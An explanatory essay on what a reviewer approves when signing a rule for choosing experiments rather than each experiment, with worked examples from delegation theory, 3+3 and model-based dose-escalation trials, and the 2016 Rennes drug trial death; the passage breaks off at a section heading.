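# Approving a rule for choosing experiments versus approving each experiment

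## What a reviewer signs: an experiment, a set of limits, or a rule

Before a laboratory or hospital runs a risky experiment, someone other than the experimenter usually has to approve it. Ethics committees review plans for drug trials, biosafety committees review proposals to alter viruses, and a safety officer may have to sign the form for a single chemical reaction. The reviewer may approve a specific experiment, with its materials, amounts and conditions stated, or a procedure that will choose later experiments based on results nobody has seen yet. Drug trials have used such procedures for decades, and laboratories have begun to have software carry them out. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry campaign in Toronto in which a researcher gave one approval and an AI agent then chose the measurements.

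A reviewer who signs a procedure for choosing experiments approves experiments that she cannot yet read. How much she can foresee about them depends on exactly what she signed, as a small made-up example shows.

### One screening campaign, approved two ways

A chemist wants good conditions for a reaction. He has six catalysts, A to F, and can heat the vessel to 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 or 80 °C. After each run he scores the yield as high or low.

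Suppose first that he needs a signature for every run. His form for run 1 reads "catalyst A, 30 °C, 5 millilitres, two hours", and the safety officer signs it. The yield is high, so he writes a new form for catalyst A at 40 °C, and she signs that. Each form lists exactly what will go into the vessel.

Suppose instead that he writes a one-page plan for a robot. The robot starts with catalyst A at 30 °C. After a high yield, it keeps the catalyst and raises the temperature by ten degrees. After a low yield, it keeps the temperature and moves to the next catalyst. It finishes when the next step would need a seventh catalyst or more than 80 °C. If the pressure in the vessel passes 2 bar, it stops and calls the safety officer. She signs the page and the robot works through the night.

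If the yields are the same, approving the plan and approving each run call for the same experiments, but the officer learns of them at different times. Suppose the first three yields are high and the fourth is low, so run 5 is catalyst B at 60 °C. Suppose also that the officer knows catalyst B gives off gas above 55 °C. She would refuse a form for run 5. The one-page plan doesn't mention catalyst B at 60 °C, so she would have had to work out for herself that the plan can lead there.

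She could have checked every combination the plan might choose. Six catalysts and six temperatures make 36 combinations, the plan can reach all of them, and checking them takes an afternoon at most. The single page also shows her that the temperature keeps rising as long as the yields stay high, which no individual form shows.

### The rule as a function

A campaign is a series of experiments run towards one objective, in which earlier results can shape later experiments. A policy, or decision rule, takes the results so far and returns the next experiment or the decision to stop. The chemist's "after a high yield, go up ten degrees" is part of a policy. A trajectory is the sequence of experiments and results that a campaign produces. A trigger is a result, stated in advance, that obliges the campaign to stop, change or return to a reviewer, as in the line about 2 bar. Single-experiment approval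 means signing each form before its run, while policy approval means signing the page once, before the campaign.

Statisticians who plan experiments write a policy as a function. Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, call the design of experiment number $t$ (its settings) $\xi_t$ and its result $y_t$. The history after $t$ experiments is the list of all the pairs so far, and the policy $\pi$ maps a history to the next design:

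$$h_t = (\xi_1, y_1), \ldots, (\xi_t, y_t), \qquad \xi_{t+1} = \pi(h_t).$$

The first design, $\pi(\varnothing)$, comes from an empty history, so the reviewer can read it off on the day she signs. Every later design depends on results, and Foster and colleagues point out that under a policy the designs themselves become random variables. On the day she signs, "the fifth experiment" could be any of a range of experiments, and a model of the results would give each one a probability.

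A fixed list of experiments can be written in the same notation, as a policy that returns the same designs whatever the results. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (Huan and Marzouk, 2016) treats such batch designs as a special case of the general sequential problem, and *Optimal experimental design* (2024) identifies feedback from results as the defining feature of sequential design. So a reviewer who signs a list has, strictly speaking, also signed a policy, but she can read every experiment in it.

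Policies that plan ahead are hard to review one experiment at a time. Foster and colleagues give the toy problem of cutting a line of length 1 twice so that the pieces are as even as possible. A policy that looks only one step ahead cuts at 1/2, and then has to cut at 1/4 or 3/4. The best policy cuts at 1/3 and then at 2/3, though the first cut looks like a mistake on its own. Likewise, an experiment in a well-planned campaign can look pointless because its value lies in what it makes possible later, so a reviewer who weighs the benefit of that one run against its risk will get the benefit wrong.

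Some published policies carry a price for danger inside them. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, writes one for self-driving laboratories, in which machines run the experiments and software chooses the next ones from the results:

$$a_t = \underset{a \in A}{\arg\max}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\,U(y,a) + \eta\, I(\omega; Y_a \mid D_t) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Cost}(a) - \kappa\,\mathrm{Risk}(a)\right].$$

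Here $a$ is a candidate experiment and $A$ is the set of experiments the laboratory could run. $U$ is the usefulness of the result, and $I$ is the information the result is expected to give about the unknown mechanism $\omega$, given the data so far, $D_t$. The weights $\eta$, $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ set how much information, cost and risk count. The laboratory scores every candidate and runs the one with the highest score.

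A reviewer who signs this formula approves an exchange rate between expected gain and accident risk. In a made-up example with $\kappa = 100$ and cost left out, one candidate has an expected gain of 12 and a 10% chance of an accident, so it scores 12 − 10 = 2. A safer candidate has a gain of 1.5 and a 0.1% chance, so it scores 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4, and the laboratory runs the more dangerous one. With $\kappa = 200$ the scores are −8 and 1.3, and the laboratory runs the safer one. No value of $\kappa$ is safe by itself, since a large enough gain can outweigh any finite risk. An experiment outside the set $A$, by contrast, cannot be chosen however large its gain. The risk term also includes only the risk that somebody has thought to estimate, so a hazard that nobody suspects counts as zero.

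### Lists, limits and rules

Besides a listed experiment or a rule, a reviewer can sign campaign limits, which the set $A$ introduces. These are the approved bounds on materials, doses, methods and budget within which any experiment may be chosen. In the chemist's case, the limits would be catalysts A to F, 30 to 80 °C, 5 millilitres and at most eleven runs.

A reviewer who approves a listed experiment knows what will happen up to its result. If she approves campaign limits, she knows what cannot happen, as long as people and machines respect them. If she approves a rule, she knows what will happen given each possible result, as long as she can work through the results. Real approvals mix these, and the chemist's page is a rule with limits built into its stopping condition and a trigger added at the end.

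Approving limits without a rule is the loosest of the three options, even though the limits look definite. An officer who signs only "catalysts A to F, 30 to 80 °C" has approved every policy that stays inside those bounds, including one that runs catalyst B at 80 °C eleven times in a row. She has also approved whatever person or program chooses the experiments, and any later replacement.

Economists have studied this kind of permission since Bengt Holmström's dissertation of 1978 and his later paper *On the Theory of Delegation*. A principal has to rely on an agent who will know something that she does not. She cannot reward good choices with money, so her only instrument is the set of actions that she allows. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) states the problem in one line:

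$$\max_{D \subseteq Y}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[u_P(y^*(\theta), \theta)\big], \qquad y^*(\theta) \in \underset{y \in D}{\arg\max}\; u_A(y, \theta).$$

$Y$ is the set of all possible actions, and $D$ is the set of permitted ones. Only the agent sees the state of the world, $\theta$. For any $D$, the principal works out which action $y^*$ the agent would take in each state, given his own payoff $u_A$. She then averages her own payoff $u_P$ over the states and picks the $D$ with the highest average. Holmström found that the agent should get more discretion the closer his preferences are to hers, as Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) recount in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, a reading list. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) showed in *Optimal delegation* that when the agent's and principal's preferences are close enough, the best $D$ is an interval, such as "anything up to 80 °C".

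For the safety officer, the agent is the person or software that picks the next run, and the state she cannot see is the results still to come. Software has no preferences in the ordinary sense, but it has an objective, and an objective of yield alone gives no weight to escaping gas. The difference between that objective and what the officer cares about plays the role of the agent's bias in the theory.

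*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) describes a cap so tight that in some states the principal and the agent would both prefer a higher action. The principal keeps the cap anyway, because an agent with permission to go higher would do so too often. An 80 °C limit can therefore be a good one even if the chemist and the officer both wish, once the results are in, that it had been 90 °C. The paper also finds that linking two decisions helps. Even when an agent is too biased to have any discretion over either decision separately, the principal can fix the sum of the two actions and let him choose the split. A laboratory equivalent would be a ceiling on the total amount of a toxic reagent used over a campaign. A reviewer of single experiments could enforce that ceiling only by keeping a running total.

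Some results in this literature also favour reviewing proposals one at a time. Hajiaghayi and Shin summarise two of them. In the first, by Jon and Robert Kleinberg (2018), the principal sees the value of whatever the agent proposes and accepts it only above a threshold. She secures at least half of what she would get if she could see every option herself. In the second, by Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024), the principal must rule actions in or out beforehand, knowing only the probabilities. She has no comparable guarantee, and even computing her best list is intractable in general (NP-hard). Together, the results show that a principal can lose value by signing in advance. However, they concern one choice rather than a series, and the first assumes that the principal can check a proposal's value when she sees it, which a safety officer often can't do.

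When the agent's task is a series of experiments, the best form of control resembles a rule. Guo (2016), in *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, models an agent who values successes more than the principal does and so wants to experiment for longer. The best arrangement is a cutoff on how likely success still seems given the results, which amounts to a trigger. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, lets the agent abandon the experiments at any time and finds that the principal's standard for approval must then depend on the history, with a threshold that falls as the experiments continue. Both models assume that the principal knows the range of possibilities, but the hazards that worry safety reviewers are often outside that range.

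### How many histories a reviewer would have to read

Why not simply work a rule through, as the officer could with her 36 combinations? Count the cases. If every result is only "high" or "low", one result can come out in 2 ways, two results in 4, and the 19 results that precede the 20th experiment in

$$2^{19} = 524{,}288$$

ways. A policy that uses all its results could return a different 20th experiment for each of them. With three possible results instead of two, the number is over a billion. Actual instruments report numbers on a continuous scale, and then the histories have no useful count at all.

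The chemist's plan avoids this because it depends only on how many high and how many low yields have come in. Its longest possible campaign has eleven runs, and the 252 different histories that can precede the eleventh all lead to the same experiment, catalyst F at 80 °C. Some far more complicated policies also ignore part of the history. Foster and colleagues show that in their setting the best policy depends only on which experiments the laboratory ran and what came out, not on their order. The number of histories is therefore an upper limit on the reviewer's work. The actual amount depends on how much of the history the rule uses, and a reviewer can ask for rules that use little.

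For rules that use a lot of the campaign's history, the reviewer can rely on simulation. *Deep Adaptive Design* simulates a campaign by drawing a possible truth from one's prior beliefs, letting the policy pick a design, drawing a result from the model, feeding it back to the policy, and repeating until the campaign ends. Ten thousand such campaigns will give a good estimate of, for example, how often the policy goes above 70 °C or how many runs it usually needs. They will cover under 2% of the 524,288 possible histories, which hardly affects averages but means they could easily miss a single bad path. No number of simulated campaigns will reveal a hazard that is missing from the model.

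Writing out an answer for each history does not solve this problem either. *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation* examines organisations that can put only a limited number of contingencies into any contract. Delegation then gives the principal less control, but it lets decisions respond to what the local manager knows. A reviewer with a two-page protocol has a similar choice between signing a short plan that ignores most results and letting a procedure she cannot fully read respond to them.

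### Risk that adds up and risk that gathers

A reviewer can miss risks even when they know every experiment that will run. The two calculations below use made-up numbers.

Take a campaign of 200 experiments, each with a 0.1% chance of an accident, independent of the others. The chance that at least one goes wrong is

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%.$$

A reviewer who approves experiments one at a time sees "0.1%" two hundred times. If her threshold is 1%, every form passes easily. The forms may be months apart, and colleagues may have signed some of them. Although no one has been careless, no one has been asked whether an 18% chance for the whole campaign is acceptable. If the institution wanted to keep that chance below 5%, each experiment would need a chance of about 0.026%, roughly a quarter of the figure on the forms.

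The expected number of accidents is 0.2 whether or not the risks are independent. If a single faulty valve is behind all the danger, accidents will come in clusters and the chance of at least one falls below 18%. In principle any reviewer can do this calculation, but policy approval makes it more likely that somebody does, because the proposal states that there will be 200 experiments.

The other calculation also starts from 0.1% but treats it as an average over the design space, meaning all the experiments the limits permit. Suppose that 99% of the space is perfectly safe and that each experiment in the remaining 1% has a 10% chance of an accident. The average is then 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1%. A campaign of 200 experiments picked at random will include, on average, two from the dangerous 1%, and its risk is again about 18%.

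A search does not pick at random. It goes where results are good, and good results often sit close to danger: yields may rise with temperature right up to the point where the mixture runs away. Bayesian optimisation, a search method that fits a probabilistic model to the results and uses it to pick the next experiment, can concentrate its runs in a small promising region, which is the reason to use it. If it puts 100 of its 200 runs into the dangerous corner, the chance of at least one accident is

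$$1 - 0.9^{100} \approx 99.997\%,$$

and the expected number of accidents is ten. Ten runs there would already give 65%. The average over the permitted space was correct and told the reviewer nothing useful, because the search never sampled that average.

One inequality covers both calculations. Write $p(\xi)$ for the chance of an accident with design $\xi$. For a campaign of $T$ experiments under a policy $\pi$,

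$$P(\text{accident}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(\xi_t)\right] \;\le\; T \cdot \max_{\xi \in A} p(\xi).$$

The middle term is the expected number of accidents. For a list of experiments, the reviewer just adds up the risks. For a rule, the expectation is an average over trajectories, so the reviewer needs the rule, a model of the results, and usually a simulation. The right-hand term requires only the risk of the worst permitted experiment, and it holds for every policy that stays within the limits. With 200 runs, a reviewer who makes sure that no permitted experiment exceeds 0.1% has capped the campaign's accident risk at 20%, regardless of who or what chooses the experiments. This is the main advantage of limits, and it depends on checking the worst point in the set, not the typical one. Delegation theory, as set out above, maximises the principal's average payoff. *Mechanism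 Design and Active Systems Theory* contrasts this with a tradition in control theory of seeking a guaranteed result, which a safety reviewer has good reason to prefer.

Approving each experiment separately would work well in the dangerous corner if the officer could recognise it, because she would see the proposed experiments getting closer and could refuse the first one. If the corner looks like everywhere else until something bursts, approving a hundred experiments separately protects nobody. After fifty uneventful runs, she is also likely to check the fifty-first more quickly than she checked the first.

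Four questions apply to any approval, whether it covers a drug trial or a robot in a chemistry laboratory: what the reviewer signed, what someone could have calculated by hand or with a simulator before the start, what stayed hidden, and what caught any problem or failed to catch it. The third question needs some care because, after an accident, a risk that nobody could have known about at signing looks much like one that nobody calculated. A better approval form would have exposed only the second kind.

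## The 3+3 dose-escalation rule: a policy whose outcomes can be calculated

Cancer doctors have used a rule much like the chemist's for half a century. When a new cancer drug is first tested in people, in a phase I trial, nobody knows how much of it patients can tolerate. A higher dose of chemotherapy usually does more against the tumour, so doctors look for the highest tolerable dose. They treat a few patients at a low dose, then a few more at a higher one. Before the trial begins, reviewers approve a protocol that contains the doses and the rule for moving between them.

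The 3+3 design is the most common dose-escalation rule. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) reviewed cancer trials published from 2020 to 2022 and found that about 74% of those that escalated doses used it. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* gives its earliest source as a pharmacology course held in Brussels in May 1972.

### Two ways past a dose

The rule counts only dose-limiting toxicities that appear within an observation window, typically the first treatment cycle of three or four weeks. These toxicities are usually side effects of grade 3 or worse on a five-grade scale where grade 5 means death.

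Three patients receive the lowest dose. If none has a dose-limiting reaction, the next three receive the next dose up. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial escalates if none of them reacts. Escalation stops if two or more of the first three patients react, or any of the second three, and the dose below becomes the "maximum tolerated dose". Some versions then treat three more patients at that lower dose to check it, which doesn't change the chance of reaching any dose during escalation.

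Let $p$ be the true toxicity rate of a dose, meaning the chance that a patient who receives it has a dose-limiting reaction. The trial can get past the dose in two ways. All three patients may escape a reaction, with probability $(1-p)^3$. Or exactly one of the three reacts, with probability $3p(1-p)^2$, and the next three all escape, with probability $(1-p)^3$. Together:

$$E(p) = (1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 \cdot (1-p)^3 = (1-p)^3\left[1 + 3p(1-p)^2\right].$$

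The rule escalates past a dose that harms 10% of patients about 91% of the time, and past one that harms 35% about 40% of the time. The chance of escalating is 50% when the dose harms 29.7% of patients, a rate that Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2016), in *AplusB*, call the rule's tipping point. They point out that doctors often assume the tipping point is 33%.

To find the chance of reaching a given dose, a reviewer multiplies $E(p)$ over all the doses below it. She could also list every path the trial might take. If she counts only the number of reactions in each group of three, two results at each dose allow escalation and five stop it, so a trial with five doses has 187 possible paths. The *AplusB* web application lists these paths and calculates the probability of each.

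### Three curves under one rule

The multiplication requires a dose-toxicity curve, which gives the true toxicity rate at each dose. The table shows the results of applying the same rule to three made-up curves. The last has the same true rates as the gradual curve, but half of the reactions occur after the observation window closes, so the trial does not count them.

| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 |
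|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradual curve:** true toxicity | 5% | 10% | 20% | 35% | 55% |
| Chance that the trial reaches the dose | 100% | 97% | 88% | 63% | 25% |
| **Steep curve:** true toxicity | 1% | 2% | 5% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that the trial reaches the dose | 100% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 8% |
| **Gradual curve, half the reactions late:** toxicity within the window | 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 17.5% | 27.5% |
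| Chance that the trial reaches the dose | 100% | 99% | 97% | 88% | 67% |

On the gradual curve, the chance that someone receives the fifth dose is 0.973 × 0.906 × 0.709 × 0.396, or about 25%. The chance that the trial then clears the fifth dose as tolerable is only 3%. The rule works well for this kind of curve.

On the steep curve, the chance of escalating past the first three doses is 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.973, or 97%. Three patients then receive the fourth dose, which is toxic to 60% of people, and on average 1.8 of them will react. The rule does its job, since only 8% of trials go on to the fifth dose, but it detects the toxicity by exposing patients to it.

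With late reactions, the chance of reaching the fifth dose rises to 0.993 × 0.973 × 0.906 × 0.762, or about 67%. The chance that the trial clears that dose, which harms 55% of patients, as tolerable rises from 3% to 36%.

The protocol would be the same in all three cases. A reviewer can do all of these calculations before she approves it, but nobody knows which curve the drug has. Hather and Mackey (2008) note in *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design* that animal tests can predict human toxicity poorly, particularly for newer drugs that act on specific molecules. They say investigators therefore often prefer to fix only the first dose and set the later ones as results come in. A reviewer of such a plan also doesn't know which later doses to list in the table.

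Since the true rate of harm at a dose is unknown, a protocol can give the chance of escalating for each possible rate. *A phase I study of pazopanib in combination with escalating doses*, the report of a 3+3 trial in thyroid cancer, gives a chance above 95% if the dose harms 5% of patients and below 5% if it harms 70%. Readers can apply these figures to their own estimates of how the rate of harm changes with dose.

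Hather and Mackey go further and work out the worst case over all curves. They fix a toxicity rate $v$ that would be unacceptable and look for the curve most likely to make the trial recommend a dose at least that toxic. It is a cliff: no toxicity at all up to some dose, and exactly $v$ from there on. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the chances that none, one, or at least two of three patients react at rate $v$. For the version of the rule that steps back down and checks the lower dose, the chance of recommending too toxic a dose is at most

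$$1 - \frac{b(1-a) + c}{1 - ac}.$$

The numerator is the chance that the first toxic dose fails at once. The denominator allows for trials that climb beyond that dose and then come all the way back down. With $v$ = 25%, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.42, $c$ is 0.16, and the bound is 57%. Like a bound based on the worst permitted experiment, it doesn't require the reviewer to guess, but it isn't very reassuring. It also covers only reactions inside the window. Using groups of four patients lowers the bound, but such a design always has at least a 30% chance of settling on a dose with a toxicity rate below 15%, even when patients could tolerate a higher dose.

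### How late reactions come

Data from cancer trials support the assumption that half of all reactions come late. *Towards new methods for the determination of dose limiting toxicities* (Postel-Vinay, Collette and Paoletti, 2014) pooled 54 trials of targeted drugs with 2,084 patients, who had 936 toxicities of grade 3 or worse in the first cycle and 1,087 in the next five. These are events rather than patients, and the later cycles cover more time, so the split does not translate directly into the table. But 18.6% of the patients had their first severe toxicity after the first cycle, too late to be counted under the standard 3+3 rule. *Delayed adverse events in phase I trials* (Welsh, Spicer and Sarker, 2018) reports a much smaller sample from one London hospital, in which 58% of the 24 chemotherapy patients with grade 3 toxicity first had it after cycle 1.

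Immunotherapy makes the problem worse. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* cites a pooled analysis of 576 melanoma patients on the drug nivolumab, in which the median time to onset of side effects ranged from 5 weeks for the skin to 15 weeks for the kidneys. The review calls counting only first-cycle side effects insufficient for such drugs.

The direct remedy is a longer observation window. *Sitravatinib in combination with nivolumab plus ipilimumab*, a kidney cancer trial, counted immune-related reactions for nine weeks and other reactions for three. If kidney reactions came as late as they did with nivolumab alone, a nine-week window would still miss at least half of them. A longer window also slows the trial. A 3+3 trial over five doses can need ten groups of patients, so extending the window from three weeks to nine could increase the observation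 time alone from 30 weeks to 90, and the patients have advanced cancer.

### If the committee signed for each group of patients

Having reviewers approve each group of three separately would do little to make the steep curve less dangerous. When the fourth dose comes up for approval, there is an 81% chance that none of the first nine patients has had a dose-limiting reaction. A reviewer who saw that record would approve the dose, because she would have the same reassuring data that the rule uses. But three patients without a reaction are weak evidence that a dose is safe. According to *AplusB*, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate at that dose still runs up to 71%.

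The reviewer could add information that the rule doesn't count, such as moderate side effects at the third dose, unexpectedly high drug levels in the blood, or bad news from another trial of the same drug. She could also ask about patients from earlier groups whose window has closed. On the gradual curve with late reactions, if nine patients have passed the first three doses with no reaction in the window, the chance that at least one of them will have a late reaction is about 45%. If she asked, she would learn of any late reaction that had happened by then. However, patients leave these trials as their cancer progresses, and in the London data only 27 of 60 patients on targeted drugs reached a third cycle.

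Real trials usually combine the two kinds of approval. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) describes a safety review committee that meets between groups of patients, reads a table of all side effects by grade and may depart from the dose the rule recommends.

Such discretion can also speed a trial up. In a trial of the cancer drug rViscumin, patient 26 had a dose-limiting liver reaction at 4,800 nanograms per kilogram. The committee decided that an earlier reaction in patient 11 should not have counted because it had resolved the same day, and gave patient 27 a higher dose of 5,600. That may have been the right decision, and the trial ended by recommending 5,600. But it shows that the numbers used in a rule depend on judgement. Hather and Mackey also describe the opposite correction, in which doctors recognise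 a reaction as drug-related only after other patients have had it, when the trial has already moved to higher doses.

### Rules that fit a curve

The 3+3 rule uses only the results at the current dose. The continual reassessment method, which dates from 1990, estimates the whole dose-toxicity curve from all the patients so far. The investigators first choose a target toxicity rate, often between 20% and 35%. Clinicians then write down a guess at the toxicity of each dose, which statisticians call the skeleton. A model bends the skeleton up or down to fit the results. In the simplest one, the estimated toxicity at dose $i$ is

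$$p_i = s_i^{\exp(\beta)},$$

where $s_i$ is the guess and $\beta$ is a single number that the trial estimates. With $\beta = 0$ the guesses stand. If reactions turn out rarer than expected, $\beta$ rises and every estimate falls at once: with $\exp(\beta) = 1.5$, guesses of 5%, 33% and 50% become 1%, 19% and 35%. The next patients receive the dose whose estimate is closest to the target.

Results at a low dose therefore change the forecast for a high one, sometimes by a lot. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues describe a leukaemia trial with five doses from 0.5 to 6 mg/m² a day, a target reaction rate of 33%, and an initial guess of 50% for the top dose. After three patients took the lowest dose without a reaction, the recommended dose under the model for the next three was the top one, twelve times higher. Applying Bayes' rule to the published settings and these three results lowers the estimate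 for the top dose to a little under 30%. Every estimate is then below the target, so the highest dose is the closest to it. The investigators rejected the recommendation and gave 3 mg/m². They eventually settled on 5 mg/m², where four of twelve patients had reacted.

Anyone could have worked out that jump before the trial, because it follows from the first possible result, but few readers of the rule "choose the dose with estimated toxicity closest to 33%" would have suspected it. Wheeler and colleagues recommend forbidding the skipping of untested doses, which prevents such jumps.

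*Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* (Love, Brown and colleagues, 2017) summarises simulation studies in which the method picked the dose with the target toxicity rate more often than 3+3 did, across differently shaped dose-toxicity curves, and treated fewer patients at doses well above or below it. In one comparison it also needed a median of three to four fewer patients to recommend a dose. Hather and Mackey object that such comparisons usually fix the doses in advance, which doctors do not do in many first trials in humans. A model with a single parameter also tends to raise the dose faster, which puts participants at higher risk of a reaction.

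A fitted curve also doesn't help with late reactions if the model gets the same first-cycle counts. Newer versions adjust for how long each patient has been observed, and designs such as *BE-BOIN* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) account for late toxicity from the start.

### What a committee can read

A committee can check the 3+3 rule from a five-line table. Under the continual reassessment method, the next dose depends on the results from every patient so far, the skeleton (the initial estimates of toxicity at each dose) and the statistical assumptions, and someone has to run software to find it. Love and colleagues report that clinicians see the method as a "black box" and worry that they won't be allowed to overrule it.

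In *Dose transition pathways*, Yap, Billingham and colleagues (2015) answer the complaint by calculating the recommended dose for every possible result of the coming groups. In a group of three patients, zero, one, two or three can have a reaction, so there are four possible results for one group and sixteen for two. For six groups, the number treated in the leukaemia trial, there are 4,096 possible sequences. A committee can read the start of that list but must rely for the rest on simulations, which some regulators will also want to see.

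Methodologists and practitioners still favor different designs. Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, reviewed 722 papers on trial methods. Over 60% of the new designs in those papers use a model of the curve, and under 10% are fixed algorithms like 3+3. Yet *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials*, from 2025, still describes the algorithms as the mainstream choice because they are simple. Since about 2010, a compromise called "model-assisted" designs has become more popular. Statisticians use a model to work out an escalation table before the trial, which a committee can read in full, and the doctors then follow the table. In the simulations that Li and colleagues cite, these designs clearly beat 3+3 and performed about as well as the fully model-based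 ones.

The US Food and Drug Administration has questioned the goal that all these rules share. Its Project Optimus, begun in 2021, and its 2024 guidance are based on the observation that the highest tolerable dose of a targeted drug or an immunotherapy may not be the best one. Riviere and colleagues summarise the guidance as saying that developers should consider late and lower-grade toxicity, evidence of benefit and patients' own reports, and should compare several doses, preferably with patients assigned to them at random.

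Decisions are harder to foresee under rules that use more of this information. *Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial* describes a design that tracks both toxicity and response to treatment. Each patient can have either, both or neither, so a group of three has 20 possible outcomes instead of four, and six groups have 64 million possible sequences instead of 4,096. The paper lists what happens if the first three patients all have toxicity at dose 3 and the next three receive dose 2. If none of those three has toxicity or a response, the trial goes back up to dose 3. If one responds and none has toxicity, it goes down to dose 1. The trial team acknowledges that such recommendations can seem counter-intuitive, and often used these lists at its dose meetings.

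## The Rennes drug trial of 2016: an approved escalation plan that ended in a death

A 3+3 trial follows a rule that sets the next step for every possible count of reactions. First trials in healthy volunteers often use a looser procedure, with a planned series of doses, a few criteria for halting, and a meeting before each increase. In January 2016 a volunteer died in a trial of this kind in Rennes, in western France. The Portuguese company Bial had developed the drug, BIA 10-2474, and had hired Biotrial, a French company that specialises in early trials, to test it.

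*Enquête sur des incidents graves* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), written for the French social affairs inspectorate, examines the trial's approvals and conduct. The French medicines agency, ANSM, which had authorised the trial, asked twelve experts why the drug had harmed people. Their findings are in ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016).

### Four studies in one protocol

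BIA 10-2474 blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance that the body makes and that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Bial hoped that more anandamide would reduce pain. Other companies had tried around ten drugs of this type, and many had been disappointing, but none had caused this kind of harm.

Biotrial applied for approval on 30 April 2015. The agency authorised the trial on 26 June, after asking for more data on impurities and on the drug's effect on other enzymes, among other things. An ethics committee in Brest gave its final approval on 3 July.

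Both bodies approved four studies under one protocol. In the first, eight groups would each take a single dose, from 0.25 mg to 100 mg. In the second, twelve volunteers would take 40 mg twice, once fasting and once after a fatty breakfast. In the third, each group would take a daily dose for ten days, with planned levels of 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 mg. The fourth, on the drug's effects in the body, never started. Each group in the first and third studies had eight members, six on the drug and two on a placebo.

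Bial and Biotrial decided jointly on every dose increase, after looking at side effects and the blood measurements available by then. The protocol required them to suspend the escalation if at least four members of a group had severe adverse events of the same kind, linked to the drug, or if at least six had significant changes in laboratory results, in vital signs or in heart tracings. They could also halt for any other safety reason. According to ANSM's expert committee, four severe cases would have ended the whole trial, but d'Autume and Duhamel, who cite the clause by number, describe only a halt to the escalation.

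A reviewer could have worked out how little these criteria demanded. Since only six people in a group took the drug, "at least six" meant every one of them. For the criterion of four severe cases, let $p$ be the chance that a dose causes a severe reaction in one volunteer, and assume that the placebo causes none. The chance of a compulsory halt is then

$$15p^4(1-p)^2 + 6p^5(1-p) + p^6.$$

If a dose severely harms one volunteer in three, the Rennes rule has a 10% chance of stopping the escalation. The 3+3 rule, which is used with cancer patients who might benefit from the drug, has a 57% chance. For a dose that severely harms half of those who take it, the figures are 34% and 83%. The actual chances at Rennes were lower, because the rule also required the reactions to be of the same kind. In practice, the volunteers' protection depended almost entirely on the companies' discretion.

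Neither the agency nor the ethics committee commented on the escalation. Bial had not rated the drug as high-risk, and the agency did not dispute that. The agency's assessors used an outdated form. The current form would have prompted them to check the intervals between groups and whether volunteers took the drug one after another.

The ethics committee came close to requiring a second review. It asked Biotrial to resubmit the volunteers' information sheets for the later studies once the doses were known. Biotrial declined because the schedule was very tight, and offered only to inform the committee of the doses. Two days later, the committee unanimously approved the trial.

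### From 0.25 mg to the fifth day at 50 mg

The first two volunteers, one on the drug and one on placebo, took their capsules on 9 July 2015. The other six in their group waited 24 hours in case something went wrong. Researchers call such early subjects sentinels. In every later group, all eight members started together.

The single doses reached 100 mg on 9 October without a serious adverse event. Daily dosing had begun on 6 October, and the 20 mg group finished on 18 December. By then 84 people had taken the drug.

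The 50 mg group started on 6 January 2016. On Sunday 10 January, the fifth day, one man fell ill. A doctor saw him four times that day, and he went to Rennes University Hospital in the evening. At eight the next morning, Biotrial's staff gave the other seven volunteers their sixth dose, five of them the drug and two the placebo. By then the man had been in hospital for more than ten hours and had got worse in the early morning, but the staff had not asked how he was. Bial and Biotrial suspended the trial that afternoon.

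The man was brain-dead three days after his first symptoms. The other five who had taken the drug also went to hospital, between 13 and 15 January according to d'Autume and Duhamel. The ANSM expert committee's report gives those dates in one place and 11 to 13 January in another. Four of the five had neurological symptoms. Two of them deteriorated for several days and still had problems with coordination and memory when they left hospital. The other two had mild symptoms and left without apparent lasting effects.

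Counts of the injured differ. Mallet, Dubray and Dualé (2016), in *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably*, count six participants with serious events, including the sixth volunteer, whom doctors admitted for observation although he or she had no symptoms. Medical Xpress' *Experts blame 'toxic' drug for deadly French medical trial* (2016) reported brain damage in four survivors. The expert committee's scans showed clear abnormalities in three survivors and the man who died, but only a tiny spot in the fourth survivor with symptoms, which had gone two days later.

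The table sets each decision against the protocol and against the duties that applied whatever the protocol contained.

| Decision | Under the protocol | Other duties |
|---|---|---|
| Start all eight volunteers at 50 mg on the same day | Allowed: the repeated-dose study had no sentinels | European guidance asked for a justification only with high-risk drugs |
| Go from 20 to 50 mg without blood measurements from the 20 mg group | Allowed: results from two groups back were enough | None specific |
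| Give the sixth dose with one volunteer in hospital | Silent: no criteria for stopping within a group | Biotrial had a general duty to protect volunteers |
| Give it without telling the others why he had left | The information sheet promised them any significant news | French law required fresh consent |
| Inform the agency on 14 January | Unclear which company should do it | French law required notice without delay, in vague terms |

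### A rule with no entry for the event

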